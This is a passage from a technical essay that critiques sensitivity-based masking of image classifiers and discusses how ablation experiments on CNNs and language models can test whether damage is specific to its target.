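| Gaussian blur | 0.0017 → 0.0024 | 0.0022 → 0.0027 | 0.0001 → 0.0017 |
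| Brightness | 0.0017 → 0.0015 | 0.0021 → 0.0017 | 0.0002 → 0.0013 |
| Contrast | 0.0034 → 0.0041 | 0.0033 → 0.0037 | 0.0812 → 0.0661 |
| Saturation | 0.0095 → 0.0034 | 0.0126 → 0.0049 | 0.0058 → 0.0176 |
| Hue | 0.0028 → 0.0045 | 0.0009 → 0.0010 | 0.0468 → 0.0325 |
| Mirroring | 0.0024 → 0.0034 | 0.0018 → 0.0028 | 0.0001 → 0.0028 |
| Rotation | 0.0020 → 0.0025 | 0.0027 → 0.0031 | 0.0015 → 0.0042 |
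| Elliptical blur | 0.0027 → 0.0033 | 0.0019 → 0.0023 | 0.0031 → 0.0043 |

With the three intermediate masks included, there are 180 published values. Of these, 83 are below the chance level of 0.0028, and only 32 are above 0.005. The 22 values above 0.01 come from six of the 36 combinations of network and augmentation: erasing in AlexNet, saturation in VGG11, and contrast, hue, saturation and colour removal in ResNet18.

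An average of 0.137 could come from very different sets of predictions. Nearly every list might contain one of the sensitive classes and some might contain two, or a third of the lists might contain three and the rest none, as could happen if screen, television and monitor always appeared together. Depending on the pattern, the average list contains between 0.69 and 1.19 of the five sensitive classes, compared with 0.025 by chance. For contrast in ResNet18, the highest index is 0.0888, or between 0.44 and 0.80 sensitive classes per list.

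A single class could account for the whole result in ResNet18. Its list for contrast is jigsaw puzzle, convertible, bubble, spotlight and hook. If the damaged network put jigsaw puzzle in the top five for 80 percent of the photographs and never put the other four there, the mean index would be 0.089. AlexNet's 0.137 can't come from one class, because one class can produce a mean index of at most 1/9, or about 0.111.

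Heavy damage can make a network give nearly the same answers to every photograph. In the extreme case, where the top five are always identical, a random list of five classes has a 97.5 percent chance of scoring 0 and a 2.5 percent chance of scoring at least 0.111. The mean over many random lists is still 0.0028, but any one list is likely to be far from it. If all 36 combinations behaved like this, the chance that at least one list would score 0.111 or more would be about 60 percent. An index 30 times the chance level is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if each photograph were an independent trial.

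Luck of this kind is a less convincing explanation for the results on four of ResNet18's twelve augmentations at once, and all four affect colour or light. But the lists are not independent, since bubble appears for both contrast and saturation, and jellyfish for both saturation and hue. A damaged ResNet18 that tended to predict a few classes whenever the colours were unusual could score well on several lists.

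Comparing the damaged network's predictions with many random lists of five classes, instead of using the theoretical 0.0028, would help show whether the overlap comes from a general tendency to repeat a few classes. If the real list scored higher than 990 of 1,000 random lists, that explanation would be unlikely. Some of the random lists should contain groups of related classes, such as three breeds of terrier, to account for similarity between classes. These comparisons require only the saved predictions.

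### Erased rectangles and screens

Screen, television and monitor fit erasing so well because the augmentation fills a rectangle with zeros, and a switched-off screen is also a uniform rectangle. Lighters and pedestals are roughly rectangular too. Kharyuk and colleagues take the high overlap as evidence that they selected the right classes. They may be right, but the resemblance is a problem for any claim about the mask. If the blank rectangle raises the score for "screen", it could both make that score sensitive to erasing and bring "screen" into the top five, without any damage to the network.

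The overlap also rises as the mask becomes narrower. AlexNet's index is 0.067, 0.079, 0.088, 0.101 and 0.137 when the top 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the activations are amplified, respectively. This is possibly because narrower masks are more specific. The top tenth of the activations may carry the strongest signal about the erased rectangle, and amplifying many others may obscure it.

Alternatively, the photographs alone may produce the bias, and the mask may only interfere with it. A narrower mask disturbs the network less, so the rectangle would have more of its usual effect. Several of the other high values are easier to attribute to the masks because they fall as the masks get narrower. In ResNet18, the index for colour removal falls from 0.0139 to 0.0033, and in VGG11 the index for saturation falls from 0.0126 to 0.0049. In AlexNet, the index for erasing rises as the masks get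 narrower.

Even narrower masks would help distinguish these explanations. If amplifying the most sensitive activations causes the bias, the index should eventually fall as the mask shrinks from a tenth of the activations to a hundredth and then to none. If the rectangle causes it, the index should stay near 0.137 or keep rising. The most important missing number is the overlap for erased photographs without any mask. A value of 0.14 would mean the mask adds nothing, while 0.01 would mean most of the bias depends on it.

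The published accuracies aren't enough to answer the question. Without a mask, AlexNet's top five predictions include the correct class for 62.69 percent of erased photographs, but even then the other four could include a screen, a television and a monitor.

The size of the sensitivity doesn't help either. The first-order index of "screen" for erasing is only 0.06, but it could be this low even with such a strong bias. When Kharyuk and colleagues estimated these indices, every image in the first set had an erased rectangle, and only its position, size and proportions varied. If any rectangle raised the score for "screen" by the same amount, that increase would not contribute to the variance, so the index would not reflect it.

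The ResNet18 results are some evidence against the simplest version of the explanation based on the photographs. ResNet18's list for erasing contains the same three screen classes, yet its overlap never rises above 0.0055. So a blank rectangle doesn't make every network predict screens, at least under a mask. AlexNet might be less robust, since it loses more accuracy under erasing than ResNet18 does. Or the rectangle might lower ResNet18's scores for screens.

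The supplementary tables also compare the sensitive classes only with predictions from masked networks. The description of the public archive, *Data for "Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks"*, doesn't state whether its files include unmasked networks' predictions for augmented photographs. Kharyuk and colleagues must have made such predictions, since they report the unmasked networks' top-5 accuracy on every augmentation.

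Even if the files don't contain them, the comparison would take little compute. A researcher could erase the same rectangles again using the archived networks and augmentation settings. With three rectangles per photograph, the 50,000 validation images would require 150,000 runs of AlexNet, about 6 percent of the number used to compute its Sobol indices for the first set of augmentations.

One could also change what fills the rectangle. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2023) discusses methods that hide part of an image behind a supposedly neutral colour, such as black or grey. Earlier studies had found that many of these colours are not neutral and that the results can depend heavily on the colour and shape of the hidden area. Erasing has the same weakness, because it replaces part of the photograph with a uniform rectangle. If AlexNet stopped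 predicting screens when the rectangle contained a patch of grass from another photograph, the bias would come from the rectangle's appearance rather than the missing part of the image.

A more direct test of the mask would weaken the marked activations instead of amplifying them. If these activations carry the signal that makes AlexNet predict screens, multiplying them by 1.5 should raise the overlap above its value without a mask, and multiplying them by 0.5 should lower it. General disruption would be unlikely to produce these opposite effects, particularly if random masks of the same size did not.

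### Explaining the lists afterwards

Kharyuk and colleagues looked at photographs of the sensitive classes and suggested why each might be sensitive. Some of their explanations are convincing. For example, changes in contrast affect how clearly one can see the edges of jigsaw pieces, and jigsaw puzzle is on the first-order lists for contrast in both VGG11 and ResNet18. As with screens, the explanation follows from what the augmentation does, and the class appears in more than one network.

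Other explanations are so flexible that almost any class would fit. For rotation, Kharyuk and colleagues expected symmetrical objects and found mushrooms and hotpots. But they also accept objects that are often photographed from different angles, such as cellular phones and abacuses, and animals that appear in various poses, such as hyenas and weasels. Nearly all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes meet at least one of these conditions.

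Some of the explanations would predict the opposite of the measured sensitivity. Tree frogs are sensitive to colour removal in all three networks. Kharyuk and colleagues note that the tree frog photographs are mostly green, and conclude that the networks don't seem to rely on colour to recognise this class. But a high sensitivity means that the score for "tree frog" changes when the colour is removed, which would make more sense if the networks did use the green. Kharyuk and colleagues also note that cliff dwellings are hard to distinguish from their mirrored copies. This would be a good reason for the class to be insensitive to mirroring, but it has the highest first-order index for mirroring in VGG11.

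Cliff dwelling is a warning about explaining numbers before checking them. It is the most sensitive class in VGG11 for five of the seven augmentations in the second set:

| Augmentation | First-order index of "cliff dwelling" in VGG11 | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.12 | Sunlit rock next to shade |
| Saturation | 0.21 | Large areas of one colour |
| Hue | 0.20 | Mostly brown tones |
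| Mirroring | 0.16 | Mirrored cliffs look the same |
| Elliptical blur | 0.20 | None |

The first-order indices of a single score can't add up to more than 1, and these five add up to 0.89. That leaves about 0.11 for brightness, rotation, the order of the augmentations, the data partition, all the interactions and the class of the image. In the last layer of a classifier, the class should matter far more than that. The values for cliff dwelling are therefore probably estimation errors, even though the appearance of sunlit cliffs seemed to explain several of them.

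A blind test would show how well the explanations predict which classes an augmentation affects. Volunteers could see the real list for an augmentation and a random list of five classes, then choose the list they expect it to affect most. By guessing, they would choose the real list half the time. For some augmentations, it would be better to measure a relevant property in advance, such as how much of each class's photographs consists of uniform rectangles, and correlate it with sensitivity to erasing across all 1,000 classes.

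### When the bias is missing

Most of the sensitive classes do not appear unusually often in the damaged networks' predictions. Kharyuk and colleagues nevertheless conclude that sensitivity without a prediction bias "seems also correct". They suggest that their method misses classes that the damage suppresses, and cite some extremely low overlaps as a sign of this.

A correct sensitivity need not produce a bias towards the class, because a change of the same size contributes the same variance whether the score rises or falls. If removing colour lowers one class's score by 3 in half the images, and in a second experiment raises another class's score by 3 in half the images, it contributes a variance of 2.25 to each score. Only the class whose score rises can enter the top five as a result. A sensitive class may also score too low to reach the top five, like "abacus" in the earlier example.

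However, this defence makes the test much less useful. Kharyuk and colleagues introduced the overlap as a way to filter the lists of sensitive classes. If a high overlap confirms a list but a low one doesn't count against it, no result can show that a list is wrong. Their judgement that the unsupported lists are correct then depends on explanations they found afterwards, which would fit many other classes too.

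The Jaccard index is poorly suited to detecting suppression because it cannot be negative and its chance level is only 0.0028, which leaves it almost no room to fall below chance. Spearman's correlation can be negative, so it can show a reversal as clearly as an agreement. *Feature Attribution Stability* (Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) combines the two measures in a single score, and has to rescale the correlation because of this difference in range.

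Some of ResNet18's values are nonetheless very low. One of the results at the lowest value, 0.0001, is for Gaussian blur with half the activations amplified, where the sensitive classes are three-toed sloth, English springer spaniel, hare, sleeping bag and lighthouse. Five average classes would together appear 1,250 times in 50,000 top-five lists. If the index rounds to 0.0001, these five appeared at most about 70 times. The validation set contains 250 photographs of these classes, so the network must have left the correct class out of its top five for at least 180 of them.

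Mirroring gives the same value with the same kind of mask. Since mirroring barely affects the undamaged network, the mask must have caused most of this loss. But the mask may not have suppressed these classes in particular. If a badly damaged ResNet18 predicted the same few classes for most photographs, nearly all the other classes would disappear from its top five predictions, whether or not they were sensitive.

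### Measuring changes in both directions

Kharyuk and colleagues write that it is not obvious how to identify the suppressed classes. A simple way is to count how often each class appears in the top five and compare the counts. Let $f_c(u, m)$ be the share of photographs with augmentation *u* and mask *m* whose top five include class *c*, with 0 standing for no augmentation or no mask. The change can then be split into two parts:

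$$f_c(u,m) - f_c(0,0) = \big[f_c(u,0) - f_c(0,0)\big] + \big[f_c(u,m) - f_c(u,0)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the augmentation on the undamaged network, and the second is the effect of adding the mask to augmented photographs. Either can be positive or negative. For AlexNet and erasing, the first bracket would measure how much blank rectangles alone make the network predict screens.

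Every list has exactly five places, so when some of the 1,000 classes appear more often, others must appear less often. When AlexNet's five sensitive classes together rise from 0.025 places per list to between 0.69 and 1.19, the other 995 classes together lose the same amount. If that loss were spread evenly, each of them would appear 13 to 23 percent less often. A fall of that size in one class is therefore not evidence that the mask targets it.

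The changes should also be measured as ratios. Suppose adding a mask raises the number of lists containing "television" from 250 to 9,000 and lowers the number containing "warthog" from 250 to 25. The difference is +8,750 for television and only −225 for warthog, although warthog has lost 90 percent of its appearances. The logarithm of the ratio treats a tenfold fall and a tenfold rise as equally large. Adding 1 to each count avoids dividing by zero when a class disappears.

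A fall in the count can mean that the network recognises a class less often or that it mistakes other things for that class less often. Each class has 50 validation photographs but appears in 250 lists on average, so at least four fifths of these appearances are for photographs of something else. If warthog falls from 250 lists to 210, the network may have stopped recognising 40 warthogs, or it may have stopped mistaking 40 wild boars and hippopotamuses for warthogs. Counting a class's own photographs separately would distinguish the two.

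For classes that rarely reach the top five, the average change in score is more informative. The archived final-layer outputs would show whether a class's score rose or fell even when the class stayed in 600th place.

With signed changes for every class, one could test the sensitivity estimates without choosing five classes or explaining them afterwards. If the first-order indices are right, the classes with the highest indices for colour removal should change most when colour is removed, in either direction. One would need to divide each change by the standard deviation of that class's score, since sensitivity is a share of the variance. Unlike a low Jaccard index, a rank correlation near zero between the indices and the sizes of these scaled changes, across all 1,000 classes, would be evidence against the estimates.

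## When is the damage specific to its target?

A mask that removes colour-sensitive activations could lower a network's accuracy on grey photographs just because it lowers accuracy on all photographs. Quirke found this pattern in the language model Mistral. Removing the five attention heads selected for arithmetic lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 0.951 on arithmetic questions and by 0.953 on another kind of question. In Llama, the damage was much smaller but specific to arithmetic. Removing the heads selected for arithmetic lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 0.166 on arithmetic questions and by no more than 0.005 on any other kind.

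Huang's experiments with GPT-2 small showed that a set of units can easily beat random controls without being clearly specific to its task. Testing for specificity means measuring the damage to several targets, and preferably removing several sets of units.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have the same problem with brain injuries. A patient who can no longer speak fluently but still understands speech may have lost something that only speaking requires, or speaking may be the harder task, which any injury would affect first. A second patient with the opposite pattern makes the second explanation unlikely. In the classic example, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension.

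Hans-Lukas Teuber named this pattern double dissociation in 1955. According to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, the pattern supports the inference that the two brain areas function relatively independently. Traditionally, this inference rests on the much-criticised assumption that the mind consists of separate modules.

Some of the criticism comes from work with artificial neural networks. In 1995, David Plaut trained a network to map written words to their meanings. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones, so they benefited more from the network's recurrent connections (feedback loops) and depended less on its feed-forward ones. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, damaging the feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, and damaging the recurrent ones mainly impaired concrete words. By standard reasoning, these results would imply a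 separate module for each kind of word, but the network had no such modules.

Chance can produce the same pattern. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism whose apparent double dissociations are the extremes of ordinary variation in performance. If a researcher damages a network in a thousand random ways, a few of those changes will leave one task intact and severely impair another. Chater concludes that, in general, double dissociation can't reliably reveal cognitive structure.

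Guided ablation can be used to support a weaker conclusion, such as that a mask damages the processing of colour more than that of shape. This can be true even if no part of the network is devoted to colour. Chance is also less of a concern for sensitivity masks than for Quirke's heads, because he selected those heads for the damage that removing them caused.

### Removing every set and measuring every target

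Double dissociation extends naturally to a matrix. A researcher selects one set of units for each target, removes one set at a time, and measures the damage to every target. The diagonal contains the damage each set does to its own target. Kharyuk and colleagues arranged their augmentations and masks this way, but compared rank correlations instead of damage.

A single comparison within such a matrix can mislead. Suppose set A contains units that matter more in general than those in set B:

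| Accuracy lost on | Set A removed | Set B removed |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 30 points | 10 points |
| Task B | 25 points | 5 points |

Set A harms both task A and task B 20 points more than set B does, so its greater damage to task A is not evidence of specificity. Comparing sets on the same task controls for how fragile the task is, but a set that is destructive on every task can still look specific. Comparing tasks under the same set avoids that error, but can mistake a fragile task for a specific target. Subtracting the average off-diagonal damage (each set on the other task) from the average diagonal damage (each set on its own task) removes both problems, provided that the effects of set and task are additive. Here both averages are 17.5 points, so there is no sign of specificity.

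### Six tasks and five language models

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied this design to two versions of Gemma 2 2B, two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, answering easy science questions, and answering hard science questions.

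Li and Subramani paired each prompt with a slightly altered one that had a different answer. They used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to estimate how much each part of the model contributed to the difference, without removing the parts one by one. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the top 10 percent of parts. A task's set consisted of the parts kept for at least half of its prompts.

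They did this at two levels of detail. The coarser parts were attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between attention steps), 234 to 1,188 per model. The finer parts were the single neurons inside those blocks, 229,376 to 350,208 per model. They then zeroed each task's set of parts and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts for every task.

Necessity compares a task's own set $S_A$ with a random set $R_A$ of the same size and composition:

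$$\text{necessity}_A = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_A(R_A) - \mathrm{acc}_A(S_A)}{\mathrm{acc}_A(\varnothing)}$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_A(S)$ is the accuracy on task *A* with set *S* removed, and $\varnothing$ means that nothing is removed. The specificity gap compares the task's own set with the sets for the other five tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task *A* loses when set *B* is removed,

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A}\Delta_A^B$$

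For example, if addition loses 60 points without its own set, and 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 points without the others, its gap is 60 − 30 = 30 points. The table gives averages over models and tasks for everything except reuse. Reuse is the median share of the parts kept for a single prompt that also belong to the task's set.

| Parts | Attribution method | Reuse | Necessity | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
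|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Removing the heads and blocks that EAP-IG selected for a task did far more damage than removing random sets, but it hurt that task hardly more than removing the set selected for another task. Sets of single neurons were much more specific. Replacing activations with their means instead of zeros gave the same difference between neurons and larger components, so the unnaturalness of zero activations doesn't explain it.

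The amount ablated may partly explain why the damage is not specific to the target task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG set for addition contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, and the model could perform hardly any task without them. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 blocks, and each task's set contains most of them, so any two sets must overlap heavily, and too few blocks remain for a random control of the same composition.

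Specificity also depended on the share of units kept. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 percent of heads and blocks for each prompt, the addition set was specific in most models. When they kept the top 30 percent of neurons instead of the top 10 percent, the gaps fell to 18.1 and 14.8 points.

The gaps broadly follow the overlap between the sets. For heads and blocks under EAP-IG, the average Jaccard index between two tasks was 0.56. For neurons it was at most 0.19, except between the easy and hard science questions, where it was 0.35 to 0.56. Li and Subramani also removed the heads and blocks that belonged to only one of two tasks' sets. Removing them usually harmed other tasks at least as much as their own. Addition was the exception, losing 95 percent of its accuracy when the other tasks lost 25 percent.

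The sets of neurons have a different weakness, which is that few neurons recur from one prompt to the next. On the task of choosing the right name, removing the recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged. A possible explanation comes from an extra experiment on Gemma 2 2B, in which Li and Subramani removed sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent when they removed the 256 features that recurred across name prompts, but removing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. The recurring features probably encoded the wording that the prompts shared, while the features that selected the name varied.

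A sensitivity mask damages the same activations in every photograph, so it could fail for the same reason. If a network uses different units for the green of a frog and the red of a fire engine, a fixed mask may miss many of the units that matter for a given image.

### Two cells on one board

Comparing two targets in a single run of a network avoids many of the differences between tasks. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) did this in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, using a small model that solves Sudoku puzzles one placement at a time. They found 91 neurons in its last layer that each activate when only one digit remains possible for a particular cell. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and 10 have two.

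One experiment used 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit. On each board, the neuron or neurons for the cell the model was about to fill were set to their mean activity. The score of that cell's correct digit fell by 11.4 and its probability fell by 0.59, while the score for the other cell rose by only 0.66.

However, the other cell's probability changed much more than its score, because the two placements were competing for probability and most of what one lost went to the other. Raw scores are therefore a better measure of off-target damage when the targets compete. Similarly, in image classification, lowering the score for "husky" raises the probability of "malamute" even if the malamute score stays the same.

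The result is strong evidence that the neurons are specific to their cells, but they are not specific to a digit. Each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell almost equally, and earlier layers have usually already ranked the correct digit first. So whether an ablation counts as specific depends on which alternatives one measures.

### Choosing fair off-targets

Averaging the off-target damage can hide one badly affected task. Suppose removing a set of units lowers the target task's score by 20 points and the scores of five other tasks by 18, 2, 0, 0 and 0 points. The target loses 16 points more than the average of the other tasks, but only 2 more than the worst-affected one.

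Quirke used the stricter comparison, subtracting the damage to the worst-hit control from the damage to the target. He tested five kinds of computation and one kind of factual recall in three models, and found clearly selective sets of five heads in 13 of the 18 combinations of task and model. For clock times in Qwen, the damage was 1.875 nats to the target and 0.486 nats to the worst-hit control, a difference of 1.389 nats.

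Even this comparison depends on the controls and the measure of damage. Qwen's arithmetic heads looked selective at first, because ablating them caused 0.364 nats of damage on the target and at most 0.051 on the controls. But when Quirke counted exact answers and used more control questions, he found that ablation lowered accuracy by 9.2 points on arithmetic and by 10.0 on the worst-hit controls. Those controls were mostly questions about clock times, which also require addition and subtraction. The heads may therefore be specific to calculation in general, or to producing numerical answers, rather than to arithmetic questions.

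*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared heads selected by their attention patterns with ten random draws of other heads from the same layers. In one model, OLMoE, removing five selected heads lowered accuracy on a name-choosing task by 18 points, while removing the randomly drawn heads lowered it by only 0.5 points on average. Xu describes this as a 34-fold difference, but that ratio is unstable because the random average is so close to zero. The standard deviation across the random draws was 5.1 points, so the drop from removing the selected heads was about 3.4 standard deviations larger than the random average.

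In another model, OLMo, removing five heads selected for continuing sequences such as the days of the week caused a drop of 80.5 points. But all five were in the first layer, where removing randomly chosen heads caused an average drop of 57.5 points. Much of the damage therefore came from disrupting the first layer, regardless of which heads Xu removed.

### Unequal tasks

Differences in task difficulty can distort the specificity gap even when the off-targets are well chosen. Suppose a network gets 100 percent on one task and 60 percent on another. On each task, removing the task's own set eliminates half the correct answers, and removing any other set eliminates a quarter. The gaps are 25 and 15 points, although the sets are equally specific.

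Dividing by the original accuracy gives 25 percent for both tasks. Li and Subramani did this in their extra experiment on Gemma 2 2B, where the average gap was 28.3 percent for sparse autoencoder features and 29.7 percent for neurons. But division doesn't help when the model can hardly perform the task. Gemma's accuracy on true-or-false expressions was 51 percent in this experiment, about chance, so ablation had almost no skill to remove.

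Heavy damage can hide specificity too. If ablating each set reduces accuracy to zero, all the gaps are zero, however much the sets differ. Small doses are therefore safer here as well.

### Are shared units a failure of the method?

An ablation may harm every task because the network uses the ablated parts for all of them. Li and Subramani suggest that models may reuse the same operations for many tasks, and that this could help them generalise. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads) belonged to the EAP-IG sets of all six tasks. One of these heads directed 34 percent of its attention to the digits in addition prompts and 47 percent to the names in name prompts, and finding the relevant words is useful for almost any task.

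Sharing can also be partial. Xu removed a group of heads in OLMoE that attend to the previous word. Accuracy fell by 58 points on continuing sequences, 38 on recalling which person lives in which city, and 6 on a task about years, but it rose by 26 on choosing names. Averaging these four results would hide that the heads help with some tasks and interfere with another.

Other evidence suggests that some of the sharing between tasks comes from the method. Li and Subramani found task-specific neurons inside blocks that were not task-specific as a whole, so the blocks were probably too coarse a unit. The selected components also depend on the attribution method. The EAP-IG and RelP sets of heads and blocks for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 between the EAP-IG sets for two different tasks.

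If units are shared because of how the network works, the overlap should persist with smaller sets and a different way of estimating importance. For image classifiers, one could compare masks from first-order indices with masks from Shapley values. The masks should also be much smaller than those of Kharyuk and colleagues, who removed at least a tenth of the activations. Li and Subramani's EAP-IG sets for Gemma 2 2B averaged 2,242 of its 239,616 neurons, just under 1 percent.

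### Which colour changes should share units?

Some augmentations are so closely related that a network would gain little from processing them separately. The table shows what five of them do to an orange pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 100 and 60. For simplicity, we take the pixel's grey value to be the average of the three, 120, and assume that the photograph's average grey value is also 120.

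| Change | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 100 | 60 |
| Colour removed | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Saturation halved | 160 | 110 | 90 |
| Contrast halved | 160 | 110 | 90 |
| Brightness halved | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Hue shifted halfway round the colour wheel | 60 | 160 | 200 |

Nearly the same units should be sensitive to colour removal and to reduced saturation. If removing colour-sensitive units affected completely grey photographs but left nearly grey ones unaffected, that would suggest an error.

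Halving contrast has the same effect as halving saturation on any pixel whose grey value equals the photograph's average. Halving contrast is also the same as halving brightness and then adding 60 to every value. A filter that responds only to differences between neighbouring pixels is unaffected by the addition, so it responds identically to halved contrast and halved brightness. Contrast should therefore share units with both saturation and brightness. This may be why VGG11's correlation for contrast changes was nearly the same under the masks for all four changes to colour and light.

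A hue shift keeps the highest and lowest of a pixel's red, green and blue values but changes which colours they belong to. Units that respond to a particular colour should be sensitive to hue shifts as well as to saturation changes and colour removal. Hue shifts should share fewer units with brightness and contrast changes.

Cui and colleagues found a similar gradient between languages when they predicted listeners' brain activity. In Mistral-8B, removing the parameters specific to one language worsened the predictions most for native speakers of that language. But removing English or French parameters affected English and French listeners more than Chinese ones, as one might expect, since English and French are similar.

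The gap between target and off-target damage should be calculated separately for related and unrelated off-targets. Suppose a colour-removal mask lowers performance by 20 points on grey photographs, 18 on photographs with reduced saturation, and 4 each on rotated, mirrored and shifted ones. The gap is 2 points for the related change and 16 for each unrelated one, which suggests that the mask is specific to colourfulness. The average gap over all four off-targets is 12.5 points, but it would fall with more colour changes and rise with more geometric ones. Researchers should decide which augmentations count as related before they see the damage.

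The strongest of these predictions, that colour removal and saturation share units, still needs to be tested with new runs. A good test would use several versions of the same photograph, much as the Sudoku test used two cells on the same board. It would also adjust the strength of each augmentation so that the undamaged network lost about the same accuracy under each one. Otherwise, even an unspecific mask could appear to target the harshest augmentation.
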